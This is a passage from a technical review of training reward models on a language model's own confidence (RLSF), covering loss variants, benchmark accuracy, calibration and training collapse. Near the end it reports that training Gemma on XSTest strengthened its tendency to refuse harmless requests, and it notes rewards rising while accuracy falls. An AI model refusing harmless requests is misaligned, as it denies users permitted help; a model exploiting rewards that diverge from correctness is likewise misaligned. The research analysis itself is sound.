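| Second verdict when the margin is below 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
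| Second verdict always | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

Reconsidering only the uncertain cases produced about 70 percent of the gain from reconsidering every case. The same approach could work for confidence labels, with a judge deciding only the pairs where the confidence gap is small. However, CAMEL's judge was trained on labelled preference data, so using it would bring back some of the labelling that confidence labels avoid. A judge without that training avoids this but is less accurate. Qwen3-14B without any preference training averaged 71.9 percent on the same benchmarks.

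### Label smoothing

Label smoothing assumes that every label has the same small chance e of being wrong. The target probability for the chosen response becomes 1 − e instead of 1. The gradient of the smoothed loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − (1 − e), which is zero when

Δ = log((1 − e)/e)

With e = 0.01, the loss for a single pair is lowest when the gap between its two scores is log 99, or about 4.6. A larger gap raises the loss, so the scores can no longer grow without limit.

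However, the targets for different pairs can't all be met. If A scores 4.6 above B and B scores 4.6 above C, then A must score 9.2 above C, but the target for that pair is also 4.6. For the four responses in the example, the loss is lowest at a compromise, with score gaps of about 3.5 from A to B, 3.2 from B to C and 3.5 from C to D. The confidence gaps for those pairs are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.45, so smoothing limits the scores but hardly distinguishes a close pair from a clear one.

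A value of 0.01 is also far too low for confidence labels. In tests by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, answer-token certainty ordered 36.7 percent of correct-incorrect pairs wrongly. Setting e to 0.367 gives a target gap of about 0.55. Users of label smoothing should therefore estimate e on questions with known answers instead of copying a small default from another task.

### Soft labels

A soft label makes the target depend on the confidence gap. One natural choice is q = σ(g/T), where the temperature T determines how quickly the label approaches certainty as the gap grows. For one pair, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = q, and therefore when Δ = g/T. With T = 0.1, the six pairs have these targets:

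| Pair | Confidence gap | Soft label | Best score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B | 0.25 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| A > C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| A > D | 0.75 | 0.999 | 7.5 |
| B > C | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| B > D | 0.50 | 0.993 | 5.0 |
| C > D | 0.45 | 0.989 | 4.5 |

Unlike the targets in label smoothing, these are all compatible. A is 2.5 above B, B is 0.5 above C, and A is 3.0 above C. Scores of 8.5, 6.0, 5.5 and 1.0 satisfy all six at once, and each is simply the response's confidence divided by 0.1. The general solution is

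r = c/T + a constant for each prompt

A reward model that fits these soft labels perfectly is therefore a scaled copy of the confidence measure. It is more convenient, because it scores a response without having to find the answer in the text, but it adds no information about which response is better. Any improvement has to come from an imperfect fit. For instance, if the search for the answer matches the wrong number, the reward model can't easily predict the resulting error from the text, so it may average the error out. But the reward model may also lose useful information, as Du and colleagues found with their classifier.

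If the aim is to copy confidence, the reward model could also predict it directly by regression. But it would then have to learn how confidence varies between prompts, which does not affect the pairwise loss.

The temperature should come from data on questions with known answers. If the more confident response is correct in 60 percent of the correct-incorrect pairs with a gap of 0.25, the label at that gap should be 0.60, which requires T = 0.25 / log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.62. The label for A > D then drops from 0.999 to 0.77. A single temperature assumes that accuracy follows a logistic curve as the gap grows, so accuracy should be plotted against the gap first to check this. If accuracy stays near 50 percent even for wide gaps, no temperature will make the labels useful.

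### Labels that the reward model revises

Iterative data smoothing gets soft labels from the reward model instead of from the confidence gap. Every label y starts at 1. After each pass through the data, the method moves the label towards the reward model's own prediction:

new y = (1 − β) × old y + β × σ(Δ)

With β = 0.7, the value that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao used for language models, a pair whose labelled preference the reward model gives a probability of 0.55 gets a new label of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.685. At a probability of 0.95, the new label is 0.965. Patterns that appear in many pairs change the model's scores quickly, before their labels have softened much, but rare patterns change the scores so slowly that their labels soften first.

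They tested this on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied the labels by drawing random winners according to Bradley-Terry probabilities. With hard labels, the test loss began to rise after one or two passes, whereas with revised labels it kept falling until training converged. When they then trained a language model with PPO, its true reward kept increasing with the reward model trained on revised labels but eventually declined with the one trained on hard labels. They also found that returning to the best saved version of the reward model after each pass helped, because one bad round of labels could harm it.

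The theory in the paper covers pairs in which each side wins some of the time, and confidence labels always have the same winner. The paper's equations still give an answer for this case. If ρ is the speed at which labels change relative to scores, the gap stops growing when

σ(Δ) = 1 − ρΔ

The final gap is about 3.4 for ρ = 0.01, 1.6 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.4 for ρ = 1. The scores are finite, but the gap depends on how quickly the reward model learns a pair, not on how far apart the two confidences are. This is a good way to limit the effect of isolated errors, but it does not protect against a mistake that recurs across many prompts, because the reward model learns that pattern quickly and keeps its label close to 1.

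### Margins and weights

A margin requires a larger score gap for pairs with a larger confidence gap. With m = 4g, the loss on A > D starts to flatten only when A's score exceeds D's by well over 3, while B needs only a small lead over C. When all scores are equal, the push is 0.95 on A > D and 0.55 on B > C, compared with 0.50 for both under the plain loss.

Rewriting the formula shows what the margin does. Because m is four times the difference in confidence,

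Δ − m = (r_chosen − 4c_chosen) − (r_rejected − 4c_rejected)

The loss is thus the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss applied to r − 4c. Hard labels still push these adjusted scores apart without limit, and the reward model must also add four times the confidence to them. A margin therefore makes the problem of growing scores slightly worse.

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to recognise good replies from a mathematics tutor. They set the margin for each pair to the difference in how many desirable teaching features human annotators had found in the two replies. On 482 pairs of expert and novice replies, adding the margin made the model much more decisive but no more accurate. The average score gap rose from 2.60 to 7.68, while accuracy went from 0.80 to 0.79, a difference of about five pairs.

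A weight multiplies the loss without changing its shape. If the weight is proportional to the confidence gap, A > D counts 15 times as much as B > C, as if it appeared 15 times as often in the data. Weighting also reduces the growing influence of close pairs. When the scores are ten times the confidences, B > C accounts for 36 percent of the weighted loss, compared with 76 percent of the unweighted loss.

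In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and weighted losses on 6,766 human-labelled pairs. The margin or weight was 1 if the preferred response was labelled slightly better, 2 if better and 3 if much better. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss, starting either from the language model itself or from a version already trained to predict human helpfulness ratings. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

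| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weighted | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The weighted loss was best in both columns, by about a point. It was also the only loss that improved on the rating model used as a starting point, which scored 93.0 percent alone. However, its advantage was not consistent on the mathematics and coding questions, which are closest to RLSF's tasks. On those questions, the plain loss scored higher when training started from the language model (97.9 to 96.0 percent), and the weighted loss scored higher when it started from the rating model (96.7 to 95.4 percent). When used in DPO instead, the three losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena Hard benchmark, which is no real difference.

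A person who calls one response much better has compared the two directly, whereas a confidence gap is the difference between two separate measurements and may be wide only because one answer contains easier tokens. Weighting pairs by the gap is still reasonable to try first, because it is a one-line change and gives the closest pairs little influence. It helps only if labels with wide gaps are right more often, which can be checked on the same small set of questions with known answers.

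### Penalising large scores

Another approach leaves the labels as they are and penalises large scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, first traced the growth in scores to the reward model's internal states. During training, the internal states of chosen and rejected responses moved further apart, and the spread of these distances also grew. The weights that turn an internal state into a score barely changed in overall size.

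Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

This formula doesn't limit the gaps by itself, because scores of +100 and −100 average zero and incur no penalty, just like scores of +10 and −10. The gradient given in the paper, however, pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size, which corresponds to a penalty on the average squared score. With that penalty, the loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap, which is about 3.9 for a single hard-labelled pair when λ = 0.01. Anyone implementing the method for confidence labels would need to check which version the code uses.

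Hong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, which groups its comparisons by difficulty.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The largest penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons by almost eight points and lowered it on easy ones by more than six, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Hong and colleagues consider this worthwhile because earlier work on RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard comparisons best predicts how well a language model trained on the rewards will perform. The benefit did not extend to mathematics, where accuracy fell from 62.1 to 60.1 percent.

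They also tried other ways to control the scores, using a separate reward model as the source of true preferences. A hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), which stops widening the score gap Δ once it reaches m, sometimes beat the plain loss on responses from unfamiliar language models. Dividing the score gap by the size of the two scores, so that only their direction mattered, did worse than the plain loss in every test. A moderate limit on the scores therefore seems safer than removing their size.

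### When only the order matters

All these adjustments assume that the size of the scores matters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that for some uses it doesn't. If a system generates many responses and returns the one with the highest score, any reward model that puts the responses in the right order makes the same choice, so doubling the scores or taking their exponentials changes nothing. They limit the argument to settings of this kind, which exclude PPO because it also responds to the size of the gaps between scores.

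If order is all that matters, an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model. It treats every chosen response as a positive example and every rejected one as a negative example, without keeping track of the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen) − log σ(−r_rejected)

When trained on all pairs from a ranking, the classifier learns the share of comparisons that each response wins. In the example, A wins all three of its comparisons, B wins two, C wins one and D wins none. The best scores for B and C are 0.69 (log 2) and −0.69, so the gap between them is finite even with hard labels. The scores of A and D are still unlimited, because A always wins and D always loses.

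Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with random errors that were most common on close pairs. Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on fixed numerical summaries of the responses, then used each one to choose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

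The results of Hong and colleagues fit this pattern. When they added the same two classifier terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy fell. Their labels came directly from the model that defined the true preferences, without simulated mistakes. Sun and colleagues also found Bradley-Terry stronger under those conditions.

Confidence labels probably have an error rate well above 10 percent, which favours the classifier. But the simulated mistakes were random and became rarer as the true gap widened. A language model can be wrong by a wide margin and in the same way on many prompts, and a classifier has no special means of handling such errors.

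Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. This finding shouldn't apply to confidence labels, because comparisons between prompts would mostly train the reward model to recognise easy questions.

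## Testing the reward model and the policy trained on it

A low training loss shows only that the reward model predicts confidence well. Finding out whether its scores are useful takes four tests:

1. Agreement with held-out confidence labels. Take responses to new prompts and count how often the reward model orders a pair the way confidence does.
2. Agreement with correct answers or human preferences. Count how often the reward model scores the better response higher when the marks come from an answer key or from people.
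3. Best-of-N selection. Sample N responses to each question, keep the one with the highest score, and count the correct answers.
4. Policy training. Train the language model on the scores, then measure its accuracy and calibration. (Researchers call the model in training the policy.)

### Why the tests can disagree

Suppose the correct response has the higher confidence in 63.3 percent of correct-incorrect pairs, the rate that Zhou and colleagues found for answer tokens. A reward model that matched every held-out confidence label would then prefer the correct response in only 63.3 percent of those pairs, and one that always preferred the correct response would match only 63.3 percent of their labels. Agreement with held-out labels is therefore almost no evidence of whether the reward model prefers correct responses, but it is still worth measuring because a large drop from training prompts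 to new ones is a sign of memorisation.

Ordering most pairs correctly doesn't guarantee good selection either, because best-of-N uses only the top of the ranking. If a reward model ranks one incorrect response first, then six correct ones, then three incorrect ones, it orders 18 of the 24 correct-incorrect pairs correctly (75 percent), but best-of-N still selects a wrong answer. A reward model used for selection should also at least beat a majority vote, which scored six points higher than the most confident solution in the MATH500 test by Du and colleagues.

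Policy training is the hardest test to predict, because PPO changes the policy's responses and the reward model soon has to score text unlike its training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that results also depend on how much the scores vary among a policy's responses to one prompt. A policy can learn little from a reward model that orders responses perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores.

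For RLSF, van Niekerk and colleagues report accuracy on benchmark pairs and the behaviour of trained policies. They do not report the reward model's agreement with held-out confidence labels or its best-of-N results.

### RLSF's training setup

The mathematics experiments use Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on reasoning generated by the larger DeepSeek R1. The multiple-choice experiments use Gemma 2 and Microsoft's small Phi-2.

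Each reward model starts as a copy of the language model it will later train. Van Niekerk and colleagues add a scalar head, the usual scoring layer, and fine-tune the copy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

They then rescale the scores linearly to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. Rescaling preserves the order of the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps, so one extreme score can leave the rest close together. For example, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 100 would become −1, −0.98, −0.96 and 1.

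Rescaling also sets the reward's zero point, which the pairwise loss does not determine, and this can affect response length. The policy receives its reward at the last token, and a discount factor of 0.98 shrinks that reward by 2 percent for each token before it. At the start of a 100-token response, the discounted reward is only 13 percent of its full value. Positive scores therefore favour short responses, while negative scores favour long ones because delaying a penalty makes it smaller.

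PPO and DPO both run for five passes with a learning rate of 0.00005. The DPO variant adds label smoothing of 0.01. Van Niekerk and colleagues compare several discount factors, but no experiment isolates the pairing rule or the loss, so none of their results can be attributed to using all pairs or to choosing the Bradley-Terry loss over the alternatives.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model scores the two responses separately and is correct if it scores the chosen one higher, so random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The mathematics subset has 447 pairs, each with a reference solution written by a person and an incorrect one from a language model.

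Van Niekerk and colleagues compared RLSF with two public reward models trained on preference data, URM and QRM, and with Alignment from Demonstration (AfD). AfD treats a demonstration answer as chosen and the model's own response as rejected.

| Reward model | Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | Preferences | 97.00% |
| QRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Preferences | 96.80% |
| AfD, Qwen 2.5 7B | Demonstrations | 89.29% |
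| AfD, Gemma 2 2B | Demonstrations | 73.12% |
| RLSF, Gemma 2 2B | Confidence | 81.43% |
| RLSF, Qwen 2.5 7B | Confidence | 76.13% |

With 447 pairs, sampling error is about four points either way. Both RLSF models are clearly better than chance, which is evidence that confidence labels carry some information about quality. They are clearly worse than URM and QRM, though. The five-point difference between the two RLSF models could be sampling error.

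The figures for URM and QRM may cover code as well as mathematics. They appear to be rounded to one decimal place, as on RewardBench's public leaderboard, where the Reasoning score gives mathematics and code equal weight. Even if they are Reasoning scores, the gap to RLSF is too wide for the inclusion of code to explain much of it.

Van Niekerk and colleagues emphasise that RLSF depends less on the starting model than AfD does. Qwen and Gemma differ by 5 points under RLSF and by 16 under AfD. But RLSF fell well short of what Qwen can do, reaching 76 percent with confidence labels when training on demonstrations reached 89 percent. Malik and colleagues also found Qwen 2.5 7B an especially good starting point for mathematics, ahead of Llama models ten times its size. The confidence labels are the most likely reason for the shortfall.

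The figures of 76 and 81 percent may overstate how well RLSF recognises correct solutions. Van Niekerk and colleagues report that RLSF used the benchmark's own prompts, though not its solutions, so the reward models may have trained on the language model's attempts at the same questions that are in the test.

The other reason is style. *AceMath* (2024) notes that the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed than the machine-written ones, which may partly explain why some reward models exceed 95 percent. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also notes that correct solutions consistently have fewer steps. RLSF's reward model may benefit from this, since it gave a verbose explanation lower scores in one of van Niekerk and colleagues' examples. A rule that always picks the shorter solution would be a useful baseline. RewardMATH avoids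 the problem by using a correct solution rewritten by GPT-4, and most reward models score about 30 percent or less on it. Van Niekerk and colleagues give no RewardMATH results.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a better test for new work. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, most of them unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. For the 183 mathematics prompts, Malik and colleagues used majority voting to find one correct and three incorrect responses, then checked every case by hand.

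URM scored 63.9 percent on these prompts. The four-way format explains only a small part of the drop from 97. A reward model that ranked the correct response above any given one of the three wrong responses on 97 percent of prompts would fail on at most 9 percent of prompts, so it would score at least 91.

One section, Ties, is especially relevant to confidence labels. Its questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers. The reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it earns further credit when the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. Training on confidence works against this, because it teaches the reward model to prefer one correct response to another. The same check is easy to run on mathematics problems with several correct responses.

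Malik and colleagues also tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of best-of-N selection. They had 113 reward models each choose from 16 responses per prompt on seven other benchmarks. The models' average selection results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, and the mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and coding particularly well. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar relationship on its own benchmark. A benchmark score is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how useful a reward model will be for selection, but a much poorer estimate of how useful it will be for PPO.

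### Accuracy of the trained policies

The table gives accuracy first and expected calibration error (ECE) second, both in percent. Chain-of-thought decoding uses ten responses from the untrained model, while the other columns use a single greedy response.

| Model and task | Untrained | Chain-of-thought decoding | PPO with URM | RLSF with DPO | RLSF with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MultiArith | 79.44 / 20.75 | 77.77 / 22.22 | 74.13 / 23.24 | 71.62 / 25.12 | 78.06 / 18.35 |
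| Qwen, GSM8K | 53.67 / 42.86 | 58.52 / 41.46 | 46.82 / 51.24 | 50.73 / 38.15 | 58.62 / 41.92 |
| Gemma, MultiArith | 98.12 / 7.43 | 99.01 / 4.12 | 97.83 / 12.73 | 96.13 / 10.52 | 98.83 / 7.81 |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 85.57 / 12.24 | 89.18 / 10.94 | 82.43 / 17.83 | 84.74 / 17.43 | 88.14 / 12.54 |
| Gemma, ARC Easy | 96.96 / 16.12 | 96.28 / 3.03 | not tested | 97.05 / 18.83 | 97.04 / 5.12 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.46 / 25.12 | 58.91 / 23.11 | not tested | 59.79 / 30.91 | 61.13 / 19.64 |

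MultiArith, like GSM8K, consists of arithmetic word problems. ARC Easy has elementary science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

With PPO, RLSF raised accuracy in five of the six rows. The gains of 6.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 5.0 for Qwen on GSM8K are larger than sampling error would easily explain. Gemma's gain of 2.6 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, is borderline. The gain on ARC Easy is about two questions, and Qwen's loss on MultiArith is two or three problems if the test used the usual 180. These estimates ignore variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning and which the results tables don't report.

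The trained policies perform about as well with one response as the untrained models do with ten. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 58.62 percent after training, while the untrained model scored 58.52 percent with chain-of-thought decoding. Needing only one response is a practical benefit, but the similar scores suggest that RLSF mostly teaches the policy to give first the answer it could already find by searching for its most confident one.

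### Doubts about the starting scores

Qwen's starting score on GSM8K is surprisingly low. Du and colleagues measured 90.37 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. That is 32 points higher than the RLSF policy scored after training. The two models differ, but training on R1's reasoning should not make a model that much worse at grade-school math problems.

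The test conditions may be responsible. Du and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning with the answer in a box, while van Niekerk and colleagues gave the model only the question. Their scoring may have missed some correct answers because of how they were written, or a length limit may have cut off long reasoning. A length limit would also explain why asking Qwen to think step by step lowered its accuracy by another nine points. In either case, part of the gain from RLSF could come from shorter or more easily extracted answers rather than better reasoning.

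Gemma's score, by contrast, looks oddly high, because a 2-billion-parameter model would not usually beat a reasoning model more than three times its size by 32 points. The paper's text gives Gemma's size as 2 billion parameters, but the caption of one multiple-choice table gives it as 9 billion, so the mathematics results could also come from the larger model. A replication should confirm both baseline scores before measuring any improvement.

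### What happened to calibration

The table from Van Niekerk and colleagues doesn't fully support their claim that RLSF improves calibration on every task without harming accuracy. With PPO, ECE fell in four rows but rose slightly for Gemma on both mathematics datasets, and Qwen lost some accuracy on MultiArith.

Higher accuracy alone can also lower ECE. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so raising accuracy by five points at the same confidence would lower ECE by five points. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.0 points, but its ECE fell by only 0.9. Phi-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by 6.7 points, and its ECE fell by 5.5. Neither result suggests that the model became better at judging when it was wrong.

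ARC Easy had the largest improvement in ECE, from 16.12 to 5.12, but the untrained model was mostly underconfident there. It was wrong on only 3 percent of questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 3 of the 16 points. Raising confidence on every question would reduce this kind of error, and training on a reward for confidence could easily do that. The best sign of more realistic confidence is Qwen on MultiArith, where ECE fell by 2.4 points even though accuracy fell too.

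Van Niekerk and colleagues also give an example from CommonsenseQA, a question about what a person gains by thinking hard about a new subject. The model wrongly chose "fatigue" over "knowledge" both before and after training, but the probability it assigned to "fatigue" dropped from 0.993 to 0.712. We can't tell from one example how common such changes are.

DPO did worse, raising ECE in five of the six rows and lowering accuracy in all four mathematics rows. On CommonsenseQA, it made Phi-2 more accurate but raised its ECE from 25.12 to 30.91. Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is better suited to this kind of reward, but the settings may also have hurt DPO. Du and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 and two passes for CRew-DPO, whereas RLSF used a rate 100 times higher and five passes. A comparison with tuned settings for both methods would be more convincing.

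The last results test for side effects using XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. With GPT-4o as the judge, Gemma models trained on mathematics or CommonsenseQA beat the original model's responses 51 to 52 percent of the time, so RLSF left this behaviour roughly unchanged. Training on XSTest itself raised the win rate to 63 percent. Van Niekerk and colleagues describe this as an improvement in safety, but acknowledge that it strengthened Gemma's tendency to be too cautious.

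### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness?

URM scored 97 percent on RewardBench, but training on its scores made both policies less accurate than before. RLSF's reward models scored 76 and 81 percent but produced better policies. This comparison can't establish that benchmark accuracy doesn't predict how useful a reward model is for training.

The RLSF reward models had two advantages over URM unrelated to confidence. They were trained on questions from the same tasks as the policy, while URM was trained on general preference data. They also started from the same model as the policy, while URM is based on Llama.

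Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models on a single policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, and also when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The difference in starting model had the larger effect, even though every reward model shared the policy's tokenizer. URM's mismatch with Qwen and Gemma was even greater.

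The scale of the scores may also differ. PPO weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten. Van Niekerk and colleagues describe rescaling the scores of their own reward models. If URM kept its original scale, the two policies trained under different effective penalties.

Malik and colleagues support a weaker version of the claim. Among well-matched reward models, those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. A low score was a warning sign, but above a moderate level, a higher score did little to improve the policy. They advise copying the training recipe of a successful reward model instead of using the finished model. A fair baseline for RLSF would start from the same Qwen or Gemma model and train on the same questions, with labels from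 people or an answer key.

### What a reward model adds to raw confidence

A reward model trained on confidence is useful only if it does something the confidence score can't. Its clearest advantage is that it scores a response in one pass without finding the answer, so it can handle responses whose answers RLSF's search would miss.

This doesn't always save computation. Du and colleagues point out that a language model's token probabilities are already available when it has just written a response. Scoring the response with the reward model takes an extra pass. Self-certainty also avoids searching for the answer without any training, because it averages over the whole response. But *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that in agent tasks, where a model uses tools to reach a goal, self-certainty rewards fluent text regardless of progress. It can also give low scores to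 correct but unusual tool calls. A trained reward model might avoid these problems, but training it on confidence labels gives no particular reason to expect that it would.

A frozen reward model has two other advantages for PPO. It gives the same text the same score throughout training, whereas the policy's own confidence changes with every update. RLSF also uses it as the starting point for the critic, the part of PPO that estimates the final reward from an unfinished response. Van Niekerk and colleagues colour each word of a response by the reward model's score for the text so far. Intermediate reasoning steps often receive positive scores, but these partial scores may be unreliable because the reward model was trained only on complete responses.

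There is no evidence yet that the reward model ranks responses more accurately than the confidence scores used to label its data. In the nearest comparison, the classifier that Du and colleagues trained did far worse on RewardMATH than the untrained model's confidence. A direct test would take little compute. It would use the same ten responses to each held-out question, select one by reward score, one by raw confidence and one by majority vote, and compare the accuracies.

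### Checking the calibration of reward scores

Papers increasingly test whether the probabilities implied by reward scores are well calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, reports expected calibration error (ECE) next to accuracy on RewardBench. Its 32-billion-parameter baseline had an accuracy of 69.56 percent and an ECE of 26.72, while its best model of the same size had an accuracy of 90.90 percent and an ECE of 5.18.

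Benchmark data usually lists the chosen response first, which distorts the ECE because the first response then always wins. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including every pair in both orders. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever response it prefers and is right on 76 of 100 pairs. With both orders, the ECE is 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14. With only the chosen response first, 76 pairs have an error of 0.1 and 24 have an error of 0.9, so the ECE for the same reward model is 0.29.

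Overconfident scores are easy to correct if some trustworthy labels are available. *WildReward* (2026) converts score gaps to probabilities with σ(a × gap + b), fitting a and b on half of the test pairs. ECE on the other half is less than 3 percent. For a reward model trained on confidence, the labels for this step have to come from an answer key or from people, because fitting to more confidence labels would only make the scores better at predicting confidence. Stretching or shrinking the gaps affects PPO but not best-of-N selection.

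Accuracy cannot replace this check, particularly in mathematics. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) used the Plackett-Luce formula to turn each reward model's four scores on a RewardBench 2 prompt into probabilities. Better-calibrated reward models generally had higher benchmark scores, but the link was among the weakest for mathematics. They suggest this is because one small error can make a whole solution wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. They leave the effect of poor calibration on policy training to future work.

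*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the same score can correspond to different levels of quality on different kinds of prompt, and that scores drift as the policy improves. A reward model calibrated before PPO may therefore become miscalibrated, so developers should check it again during training, using the policy's latest responses to questions with known answers.

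## When confident answers are wrong

A confidence ranking labels every pair correctly only if the correct responses come first. Suppose that only B is correct in the earlier example, where A, B, C and D have confidences of 0.85, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10. Three of the six pairs then compare a correct response with an incorrect one. The ranking labels B > C and B > D correctly but gets A > B wrong. The other three pairs (A > C, A > D and C > D) compare two wrong answers, so they teach the reward model only which wrong answer the language model was more confident in.

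| Only correct response | Right labels | Wrong labels | Pairs of two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If only D is correct, the reward model learns to give the correct answer the lowest score. With ten responses and the only correct one ranked last, nine of the 45 pairs get wrong labels and the other 36 compare two wrong answers. Dropping pairs with the same answer on both sides doesn't help here. If A, B and C share one wrong answer, only the three pairs with D remain, and all three are labelled wrongly.

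### Why more pairs don't cancel the mistake

Suppose that one of ten responses is correct and that a different annotator compares it with each of the other nine. If each annotator has an independent 30 percent chance of error, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is 30 percent with one label, 22 percent with three and 10 percent with nine. Adding confidence labels doesn't reduce the error in this way, because if the model's confidence in the correct response is far too low, all nine labels are wrong.

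Mistakes on different prompts can still cancel out, because the same network learns from all the prompts. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied this in policy training with majority-vote rewards, where a response earns 1 if it gives the most common answer to its question and 0 otherwise. On five Qwen and Llama models, they compared majority-vote updates with updates based on correct answers. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction, even though many of the majority answers were wrong.

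Their explanation is that a question's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch account for the rest. In the first training batch of one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimate that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors share a direction. If each label has an independent chance e of being wrong, the expected update keeps its direction and its size is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so an error rate of 30 percent leaves 40 percent of its size. This also holds for a reward model whose scores are all equal, since reversing a label reverses the gradient. In the experiments, random errors in up to 30 percent of labels left the direction intact. Wilson and colleagues then reversed the same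 share of labels by a single rule, choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, and this destroyed the direction.

Confidence labels probably contain both isolated and recurring errors. A search that finds the wrong number in one response causes an isolated error, but a bias towards multi-token answers would affect many prompts. In the same tests, rewards that favoured confident responses fell measurably short of correct answers, and so did a learned reward model. RLSF uses both confidence and a learned reward model, although the tests did not include its answer-only disparity.

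### How confidence rewards sharpen a model

Several methods reward the policy directly for confidence or agreement, without pairs or a reward model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He and colleagues explain what these rewards do, starting with majority voting. Let p be the total probability of all responses that give the most common answer. If training balances the reward against a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the best new value is

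new p = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.40 and β = 1, the new value is 0.64. Repeating this from each new model gives 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong majority grows as quickly as a right one.

He et al. call this sharpening, because training amplifies the preferences that the model already had. They prove that p approaches 1 as long as the most common answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. A real update covers only part of the distance in the formula. They extend the argument to confidence rewards, including RLSF's disparity, but do not train a model on that reward.

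They also trained a small Qwen3 base model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500, rewarding a high average log-probability. After 100 passes, the model's greedy answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the most confident sampled response was usually correct, which is also the condition for confidence labels to work.

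Sharpening a model on one problem can improve its answers to others, even when its most confident response to the first problem is mostly wrong. When trained on six such problems, one at a time, the model began to answer two unseen problems correctly. This improvement can't be explained by looking at each question alone, but it fits the finding by Wilson and colleagues that most of the change on any question comes from training on other questions.

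### Early gains and later collapse

When He et al. trained the same model on about 17,000 competition problems, training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, benchmark accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of responses across five kinds of reward, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

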